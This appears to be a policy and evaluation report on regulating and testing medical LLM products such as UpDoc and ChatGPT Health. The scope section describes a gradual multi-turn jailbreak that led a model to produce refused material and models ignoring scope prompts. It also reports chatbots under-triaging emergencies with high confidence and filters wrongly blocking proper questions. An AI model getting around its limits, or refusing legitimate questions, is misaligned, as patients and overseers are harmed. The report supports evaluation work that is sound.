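UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the best public example of this design. A clinician prescribes the app and sets the patient's plan, including the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rules for changing the dose. The patient reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and insulin taken by typing, chatting or speaking. A conversation service collects this information, and a separate clinical service computes the next dose from the clinician's plan.

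The summary the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter describes further limits. A single adjustment can change the dose by no more than 20% unless the clinician decides otherwise. The app records whether a patient has a symptom but doesn't interpret it. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells them to seek medical attention.

The FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281) as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025, finding it substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator into which patients type their readings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists both clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "not applicable". The company did no clinical testing for the clearance, but it did test the app's software, its security and whether patients and clinicians could use it without dangerous mistakes.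 Non-clinical performance is probably marked "not applicable" because the form was designed for laboratory tests.

This is defensible if the main danger lies in calculating the dose, since d-Nav already did that and the conversation was the new part. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) argues that the main question about the LLM in such a design is whether it extracts the right facts and sends them to the right place, rather than whether it invents a dose.

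Suppose a patient who takes 40 units says that her morning reading was "one fifteen", and the app records 150. A reading of 115 is within a typical target range of 80 to 130, but 150 is above it. The code could then correctly apply the clinician's rules to the wrong number and raise her dose to as much as 48 units. If the same mistake recurred at the next two adjustments, her dose could reach 69 units, enough to risk a dangerous fall in blood sugar. The clinician's maximum dose might stop the increase earlier, and averaging several readings would reduce the effect of a single error. The published summaries don't report how often such errors occur, which is what a clinic would most want to know before relying on the conversation.

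Innolitics traces the company's work to a randomised Stanford trial of voice-based AI for managing insulin, conducted in 2021 and 2022. The trial is good evidence that the general approach can work, but weaker evidence about the LLM in the cleared product, because the public record does not identify that model or its version.

### Why the government can deny having authorised generative AI

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for the first medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models". In September, Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the US health department, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI.

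Both statements can be true if the department counts only devices in which generative AI produces the regulated output. In UpDoc, that output is the insulin instruction, which fixed code computes. The FDA's 2024 definition, which requires generative methods to be integral to a device's output or functionality, allows this reading. The clearance letter and the FDA's decision summary describe chat and voice as ways to enter data, and neither mentions a language model or generative AI.

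Alternatively, the company and the department may have had different products in mind. At the time, Innolitics could not tell whether UpDoc's announcement referred to the December device or to a newer one whose clearance was not yet public. The first explanation seems more likely, because the announcement fits the older device's design. Either way, the clearance is not a precedent for letting an LLM choose a treatment.

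The law firm Steptoe expects later companies to let the model make slightly more of the decision with each new product. The FDA cleared UpDoc's app to give insulin instructions, but the company's announcement already advertises a platform that also triggers follow-up tests, helps with laboratory orders and completes tasks on a clinician's behalf. Some of those functions may not need clearance. But advertising can be evidence of intended use in the US, so a company can broaden a product's intended use without changing the code.

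### The US exemptions that makers can aim for

A maker can also narrow its product enough that the FDA doesn't review it. In January 2026, the agency revised two policies that make this easier.

US law does not treat software as a device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules for low-risk products that link a healthy lifestyle to certain chronic conditions (*General Wellness*, 2026). An app's maker may claim that breathing exercises can help people live well with migraine, but not that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

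For products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, the FDA considers the user interface and the product's functions as well as its advertising. A smart ring's app may suggest that the wearer see a professional, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. An LLM that explained the ring's readings could break these conditions in a reply the company had not planned. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the revised policy does not specifically address AI-enabled products and that questions about generative AI remain.

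How the FDA treats a product still depends largely on how its maker describes it. National Law Review reports that in July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, about a blood pressure feature. The agency objected to the company's claims, including one about "medical grade" insights. Under the 2026 policy, a wearable may show blood pressure for wellness purposes if its maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. The wearer could see the same number in both cases. The FDA states that qualifying for the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

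The second policy, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), covers software that advises health professionals. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
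- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third condition. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency does not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out. The maker of an LLM product will therefore often have to judge for itself whether the exemption applies, perhaps for answers it has never seen.

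The FDA draws firmer distinctions based on how urgent a decision is and who receives the advice. It may be lenient with software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease for a doctor, but not with software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, because the doctor may have no time to check it. Software that advises patients is a device. The urgent-care assistant would not qualify for leniency, because its advice is urgent and goes to patients. If its maker sold the same LLM to doctors as a tool for choosing care for chronic back pain, it might avoid review.

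The FDA also gave software makers less help with evidence. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January, although its revised policy on decision support still cites the international version of that guidance.

### General chatbots that disclaim medical use

UpDoc's maker stated a medical use and built hard limits around it. General chatbots reach far more patients, but their makers state a non-medical use and set much looser limits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) says that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. ChatGPT Health, a separate space for these questions, lets users connect their medical records and helps them understand test results. OpenAI began opening it to all US adults in July 2026 and states that it is "not intended for diagnosis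 or treatment".

Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* finds similar language in the terms for Claude's health features, and both companies disclaim liability for the accuracy of health-related output. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview.

A disclaimer does not stop people from asking a model what to do about their symptoms. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of emergencies. That figure is based on 64 responses to four written cases, which covered only worsening asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The product made no such error in a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 17%, so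 the result depends heavily on which emergencies the testers choose.

Measured under-triage also depends on how the question is asked. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* tested six leading models, not including ChatGPT Health, on the same four cases. When the models had to answer the original prompt with a letter, 17% of responses were under-triaged. When they answered a patient-style message in their own words, 50% were, though all of those under-triaged answers recommended care the same day. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, and a single-turn test can't show what the models would have advised after the patient replied.

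The danger remains in newer models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little care in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The samples are small, but even the lowest rate would be hard to accept in a product sold for triage.

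The gap between authorised and actual use is widest in mental health. Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorised no AI-enabled mental health devices, while OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide.

### Whether foreseeable use should count as intended use

Under US law, a maker's knowledge that its product is used in other ways is not enough to establish an intended use, so critics want intended use to be judged by what people actually do with the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that chatbots with disclaimers still function as triage tools for the millions who consult them. A company that can see in its own records that people ask about chest pain every day would have difficulty claiming that this use is unexpected.

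If every foreseeable use counted as an intended use, every general chatbot would be treated as a medical device, an investment adviser and a lawyer, and search engines might be too. Developers could respond by blocking these subjects, and people without a doctor would then lose advice that is often good. The rule would also treat a company that discourages medical use much like one that profits from it.

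Design is a better dividing line, and US law already treats it as possible evidence of intent. Plain ChatGPT answers medical questions because it answers nearly all questions, whereas ChatGPT Health invites users to bring their laboratory results, and OpenAI evaluates the model behind it partly on whether it escalates care appropriately. Both choices are sensible, and they make it harder to claim that the product has nothing to do with medical decisions. The FDA has not said that they make ChatGPT Health a medical device.

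Courts and states may act first. Steptoe reports that Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed psychiatrists. The state objects to the chatbots' statements to users, regardless of the company's terms.

Developers could also have smaller duties for foreseeable uses than for intended ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may warrant safety evaluation before sale, as medical devices do, and that at a minimum an outside test should show that it handles emergencies safely. That minimum is a good rule for a general chatbot with millions of health users. Testing it on a few thousand conversations about emergencies would cost its developer very little, and the developer would not have to prove that the chatbot provided good medical care overall.

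### The EU's answer

The EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks of both the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that could well result from ordinary human behaviour.

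This is close to the middle position on foreseeable use, but the duty to consider misuse applies only once a system counts as high-risk, and that classification depends mainly on its intended purpose. Under these rules, a provider that presents its chatbot as a general assistant may therefore never have to assess how well it triages asthma.

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside body's approval under other EU laws, as a lot of medical software does. A system is also high-risk if its purpose is on a list in the Act.

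| Field | High-risk purpose | A related purpose that is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Triage of emergency patients | Booking a routine appointment |
| Credit | Judging whether a person is creditworthy | Detecting financial fraud |
| Insurance | Assessing risk or setting prices for life and health cover | Pricing car insurance |
| Courts | Helping a judge to research facts and law or apply the law to a case | Helping a lawyer to draft a contract |

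The urgent-care assistant would probably be high-risk both as a medical device and as a triage system. A listed system can avoid this classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. A program that sorts loan documents by date could qualify for this exception, but not one that ranks the applicants. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasons.

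If a firm changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk, the Act makes that firm its provider. A bank becomes a provider, for example, if it buys access to a general chatbot, prompts it to score loan applicants and uses the scores to decide who gets credit. Its duties then include testing, documentation, risk management and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the rules. The bank's position is less clear if one loan officer pastes a single application into the chatbot without the bank's knowledge. The bank has hardly changed the product's purpose, but that would be hard to argue if the practice became routine.

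The chatbot's original provider must then give the bank the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service could therefore leave the bank responsible for a product it can't examine, although the model's developer would still have to give the bank the general documentation that the Act requires.

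Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and access they will give. The provider must give deployers, such as a clinic chain, instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how people should oversee it.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for purposes on the Act's list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules generally cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed that medical device law should contain most of the requirements for medical AI. Existing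 EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

### Whether a scope holds in conversation

Few people deliberately take a product beyond its scope. A patient might ask the urgent-care assistant about a sore throat, then how long antibiotics take to work. She mentions that she has some amoxicillin left from last year and asks, "Would 500 be enough?" Each message follows from the last, but the assistant is now close to prescribing. A filter that checks only the latest message could miss this, because that message contains a number but no drug name. The maker needs a filter that checks the whole conversation, and tests long enough to detect a gradual move out of scope.

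The same gradual approach works for people who mean to break the limits. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan began with harmless questions and built on the model's own replies until it produced material it was supposed to refuse. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like decision support* (2025), Gary Weissman, Toni Mankowitz and Genevieve Kanter found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a medical device, even when prompts told them to stay within the FDA's criteria for non-device software. Those models are now old, and newer ones follow instructions better, but the result is a good reason not to accept a prompt as proof that a model will stay within its intended use.

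Ordinary remarks can also change a model's advice. In the ChatGPT Health test, some borderline cases included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms. The product's advice shifted in 13.3% of responses to those cases, compared with 3.3% without the remark. Nearly all of the shifted advice was acceptable, because doctors had judged two levels of care reasonable for each borderline case. But no maker would have intended the remark to have this effect, and patients often repeat such remarks.

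Having the LLM hand over to a nurse whenever it is unsure can contain these problems only if it reports low confidence when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots gave too little urgency to an emergency 23 times and rated their confidence as high each time, so a handover rule based on those ratings would have caught none of these errors.

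Safeguards can also respond to the wrong details. ChatGPT Health has a banner that directs people in crisis to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with messages about a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. A developer that had tested only the first version would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

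Tighter filters also block more proper questions. Suppose 100,000 patients use the urgent-care assistant in a year, and 5,000 of them ask for something outside its scope. A filter that stops 99% of those requests lets 50 through. If it also blocks 5% of the 95,000 proper questions, it turns away 4,750 patients. If 2% of the proper questions concern emergencies, about 95 of the patients it turns away need urgent help, so the filter may do more harm by blocking them than by missing the 50 out-of-scope requests.

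A refusal should still tell the patient where to get help. For example, when a patient has an unlisted symptom, UpDoc locks and tells them to seek medical attention. But even a safe lock can defeat the app's purpose if it happens every week for trivial reasons and the patient's insulin never reaches the right dose. The maker should count the locks that a clinician later judges unnecessary.

### Evidence that a scope is real

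A maker that relies on fixed code to limit doses can test those limits without knowing what the LLM will do. Engineers would replace the LLM with a program that sends the worst output they can devise, such as impossible blood sugar readings or a direct order to triple the dose. If no dose exceeds the clinician's limits, the limits hold for any LLM behind the same interface. Testers would separately measure how accurately the real LLM records what people with different accents and ways of speaking tell it.

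Limits that depend on the LLM or a filter must be tested with many conversations. The maker of the urgent-care assistant could commission 3,000 that begin within its scope and then try to leave it through gradual drift, pleading, false claims to be a nurse or role play. If the assistant never prescribed in these tests, its true failure rate under such attempts would probably be below 0.1%. Testers from outside the company should write many of the conversations, because people who build a filter tend to test phrases they already had in mind.

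The same test needs an equal number of permitted questions that resemble forbidden ones. "How much ibuprofen should I take?" is a request for a dose, which the assistant must not give, while "I took too much ibuprofen, do I need to go to hospital?" is a question it is meant to answer. If the maker reported only the results on forbidden questions, a product that refused everything could get a perfect score.

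After release, the maker should sample real conversations and publish what people use the product for. If one in ten patients asks the assistant about doses, the intended use on the label no longer describes how the product is used. A regulator could set a limit in advance, such as 5% of conversations. If an unlisted use exceeded that limit, the maker would have to either block it effectively or test the product for it.

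## Do supervising professionals catch the errors?

If the urgent-care assistant sometimes misses a stroke or prescribes when it shouldn't, the clinics could have a nurse approve every reply before the patient sees it. Regulators and professional bodies often accept weaker evidence for a tool because a doctor, lawyer or adviser will check its output. That makes sense only if these professionals notice the errors that matter.

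### What a reviewer needs

Professionals need time to check an LLM's output. *For the record*, a review of software that turns consultations into draft notes, reports that clinicians in a simulation spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft. At that rate, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing, and a clinic that bought the software to save time may not set aside that much.

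The nurse also needs a way to learn the facts without relying on the assistant. If she sees only a summary saying that a patient is dizzy and skipped lunch, she can't know that the patient also mentioned a weak arm. Omissions are hard to find because everything in the summary may be correct. Even with the full conversation, she needs the skill to recognise a warning sign. She also needs some reason to doubt the reply, which is hard to find after 200 good ones in a row.

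Review can work well under the right conditions. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who remembers the conversation can spot a wrong word, and errors were so common that there was little reason to trust an unread note.

Better tools weaken that reason. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or act on its wrong advice. A nurse could miss a stroke because the assistant raised no alarm, or drop her correct suspicion after a reassuring reply.

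### Professionals' average results

The best-known early trial found little benefit from giving doctors an LLM. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on up to six written cases in an hour. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a median score of 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

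Later trials were more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one from 2025, in which physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care but took longer. In another, from 2026, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. But doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Doctors who corrected the AI's errors and kept its correct answers would have outperformed it, so those in the trials probably missed some errors, overruled some correct answers, or both.

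Medical students with access to ChatGPT-4o did beat the model alone in a trial reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 68 students in Germany three written cases of joint and immune disease, and let half of them use ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary websites. That half put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the other students and 71.6% for the model alone. The cases were typical, and staff made sure that the students entered all the details, whereas members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial often failed to do so.

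The results differed in one case, that of a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis who had had symptoms for four months. The model gave the correct diagnosis only 17.6% of the time and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition begins before the age of 16. The share of students in the LLM group with the right answer fell from 73.5% before they consulted the model to 52.9% afterwards. Only one of these 34 students chose the juvenile disease before using the model, and 13 chose it afterwards.

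All the students could see the patient's age, which was enough to expose the mistake. Only two asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

Before the students used the LLM, the more confident ones were more often right, but afterwards their confidence no longer predicted their accuracy. A clinic that told its nurses to ask for a second opinion only when they felt unsure could therefore miss many of the errors.

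### Why a better average can hide more serious errors

Suppose doctors correctly diagnose 8,000 of 10,000 patients without an LLM and 9,000 with one. Fifty of these patients have a dangerous illness that the LLM fails to recognise. Doctors would identify 40 of the 50 without the LLM, but only 25 after reading its reassuring answer. Correct diagnoses rise by 1,000 overall, even though doctors miss 15 more of the dangerous cases.

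Some hospitals might reasonably accept that trade, depending on what the other 1,000 patients had. But they couldn't make that choice if a trial reported only the rise from 80% to 90%.

### Experiments with errors in the advice

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-generated replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

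epocrates adds that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since they missed far more than that, they must often have edited a draft and left the error in. This matters for how hospitals interpret their own records. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always edited the ones they sent. Their selectiveness may protect patients, but a high editing rate is poor evidence that they catch mistakes.

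Training professionals to evaluate AI output doesn't ensure that they catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

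Doctors who received the flawed recommendations chose the right diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Both figures include cases where the recommendations were sound. If the errors affected only the three cases with flawed recommendations, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether a flawed tool was worse than none.

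Experience helps professionals catch errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from an LLM or any real AI system, but the radiologists' task was much like checking an LLM's output.

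The results in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) are more encouraging. Wrong advice from an AI tool led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This somewhat understates how often wrong advice misled them, because the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

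*A large language model for complex cardiology care* tests an LLM in a way that is closer to how a specialist would use one. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of answers from AMIE, Google's medical LLM. A cardiologist overseeing AMIE noticed most of the hallucinations, and the combination made fewer errors overall. This is good evidence that experts can supervise an LLM in their own field, although the error count relies on cardiologists' reports and may omit errors they didn't notice.

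People who favour relying on professionals can also point out that many experiments on automation bias tested people unlike the professionals who would be supervising. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working faster. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence or none. But the physicians in Biro's study were also doing a familiar task, and they still missed most of the errors.

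Part of the difference is probably due to how hard the advice is to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder for them to verify. Explanations from the tool don't reliably help, and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

Most of these experiments also made errors far more common than they would be in a good product. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44. People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Nurses checking a very accurate assistant might therefore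 catch a smaller share of its errors than these experiments suggest.

### Invented citations in court

Errors that lawyers miss sometimes become public because opponents and judges look up the cases that a filing cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from about 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

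New cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though he may still find more from recent months. He mainly credits better models and tools, so the fall is not evidence that lawyers check more carefully. Pfefferkorn, who studies AI policy at Stanford, had earlier observed that the problem persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

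Nobody can calculate a catch rate from these numbers. The database leaves out fabrications that lawyers removed before filing and those that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But hundreds of lawyers still missed errors that were easy to check, since a free website can show whether a cited case exists. Review by a second professional doesn't always help either. For one murder appeal in Georgia, the database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having used AI, and the state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's order in May 2026.

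Other errors take more skill to find. Hicks cites research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The cited cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed these errors. As models invent fewer cases, subtler errors like these will make up a larger share of those a supervising lawyer has to catch.

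Randomised trials of legal work suggest that AI improves quality more reliably than accuracy. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had law students do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, or with no AI. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and that both tools improved the quality of work on four of six assignments, mainly its clarity, organisation and professionalism. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, while work done with Vincent AI contained three, about as many as work done without AI. Students using o1-preview could have checked their citations, but some hallucinations still reached the final draft.

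In a second trial, about 100 law students worked on a problem with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those who used it to synthesise legal sources improved their work by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. At the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse. The students had written these memos themselves and knew the material, yet they accepted harmful changes. Practising lawyers might do better in both trials, especially in their own specialties.

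### What this means for finance

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a problem that required combining financial data with interview notes. They chose it because GPT-4 tended to give a plausible but wrong answer. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those who didn't. Current models might solve that problem, but a financial analyst would still face the same difficulty wherever a newer model fails.

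Catch rates from medicine or law may not apply to bank staff. A loan officer can check an LLM's income figure against a payslip in a few seconds. A financial adviser who reads an LLM's summary of a customer's wishes has a harder job, because the summary may leave out that the customer needs the money next year. A bank could measure how often its staff catch errors in each kind of review by inserting errors into old files.

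### Testing the reviewer and the tool together

Human review can replace much of the testing when the reviewer can quickly check each output against its source and has time to correct mistakes, as when a solicitor compares a payment reminder with the unpaid invoice. Review is a much weaker substitute when the reviewer knows the case only from the tool's output, or when the likely error is an omission. Review that is only a formality protects nobody. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that a lawyer's certificate shows that a review took place, but not that it was effective.

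In the earlier example, the urgent-care assistant missed 60 emergencies a year. If nurses overlooked two thirds of its errors, as the physicians in Biro's study did, 40 of those patients would still get the wrong advice. If nurses caught 95%, three would. A regulator who is told that a nurse checks every reply also needs to know roughly what share of the errors nurses catch.

To find out how often nurses catch the assistant's errors, the maker has to test the nurses and the assistant together, because seeing the assistant's reply changes the nurses' judgement. The maker could ask 30 nurses to review 200 past conversations each, at the pace of a normal shift. Ten of each nurse's 200 replies would contain a serious planted error, and some of these errors would be omissions. With 300 planted errors, the maker could estimate the catch rate to within roughly five percentage points. Other nurses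 would handle the same patients' conversations without the assistant, to show whether using the assistant makes nurses more or less likely to recognise an emergency.

The maker should report the catch rate for serious errors separately from average accuracy, along with the time per case and how often nurses rejected good advice.

The clinics could continue the test after launch. Airport security services already run similar tests with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether screeners notice. A clinic's software could occasionally show a nurse a faulty reply and withdraw it before it reached the patient. Nurses who knew about these tests would also have a reason to keep doubting an assistant that is nearly always right.

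## How much can testing before release detect, and at what cost?

Planted errors can show how many of the urgent-care assistant's mistakes the nurses catch, but the clinics also need to know how often the assistant makes dangerous ones. If dangerous mistakes are rare, testers may need thousands of cases to see even one.

### How many cases a test needs

If the assistant handles 250 test cases without a serious error, its true serious-error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, it would pass all 250 cases about 5% of the time (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05), so 1.2% is the upper limit at 95% confidence.

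If testers find no serious errors, they can estimate the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases tested. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If they find one error in those 3,000 cases, the limit rises to about 1 in 630. Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100 serious errors a year among 100,000 patients.

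The table shows how likely a test is to include at least one error of a given kind.

| True rate of the error | 100 cases | 3,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 95% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |

Showing that patients are better off usually takes more people. Suppose 4% of the clinics' patients now get care too late, and the maker believes the assistant would cut this to 3%. A trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, needs about 5,300 patients in each group. The usual formula, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, is:

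*n* per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a fall from 4% to 3% would take 7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 5,300 patients per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the required sample grows quickly as the benefit shrinks. Detecting a fall from 4% to 3.5% would take about 22,700 patients per group.

The formula also requires patients' results to be independent. But patients who see the same nurse depend on her skill, so 100 of her patients provide less information than 100 patients who each see a different nurse. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by a design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per nurse and *ρ* measures how alike their results are. With 101 patients per nurse and a *ρ* of 0.01, the design effect is 2, and the trial needs 10,600 patients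 per group.

### Why repeated runs are not extra patients

The same correction applies to benchmarks. If testers run 500 written cases five times each, they get 2,500 replies, but a model that misreads one description of a stroke will probably misread it on most of the five runs. If *ρ* is 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, and the 2,500 replies give about as much information as 600 independent ones. Repeating a case shows how much the advice varies for one patient, but it adds very little information about other patients.

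Simulated chats tend to repeat one another when one LLM plays every patient. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, all ten simulated patients usually chose the same level of care, so nine of them added little information. A maker that advertises a million simulated conversations may have tested only a few hundred distinct situations.

Testers can still find some rare harms with very few cases if they choose the cases deliberately. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding, and the assistant misses one in ten of these, so the error affects one patient in 10,000. Testers sampling ordinary patients would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. If they used written cases of ectopic pregnancy instead, they would need about 30, provided that the cases differ from one another and resemble what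 real patients say. Testers can write such cases only for dangers that someone has thought of.

### What 307,000 test calls could detect

Hippocratic AI, a US company, has tested its voice agent on an unusually large scale. The agent phones patients about follow-up care, health education and administrative matters, but does not diagnose. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* reports that 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated more than 307,000 calls, or about 49 per evaluator. Nurses reviewed the errors that testers flagged, and physicians settled the harder ones.

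The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% in the first version to 99.38% in the fourth. The rate of advice that could do severe harm went from 0.06% to 0.10% and then to 0.00%. One new version may therefore have been worse on the most important measure, even as overall accuracy improved. A test of 1,000 calls could not have shown this, because either version would have made about one such error. Reliably distinguishing 0.06% from 0.10% takes about 78,000 calls per version. This programme averaged roughly that many, so even here the rise could be due to chance.

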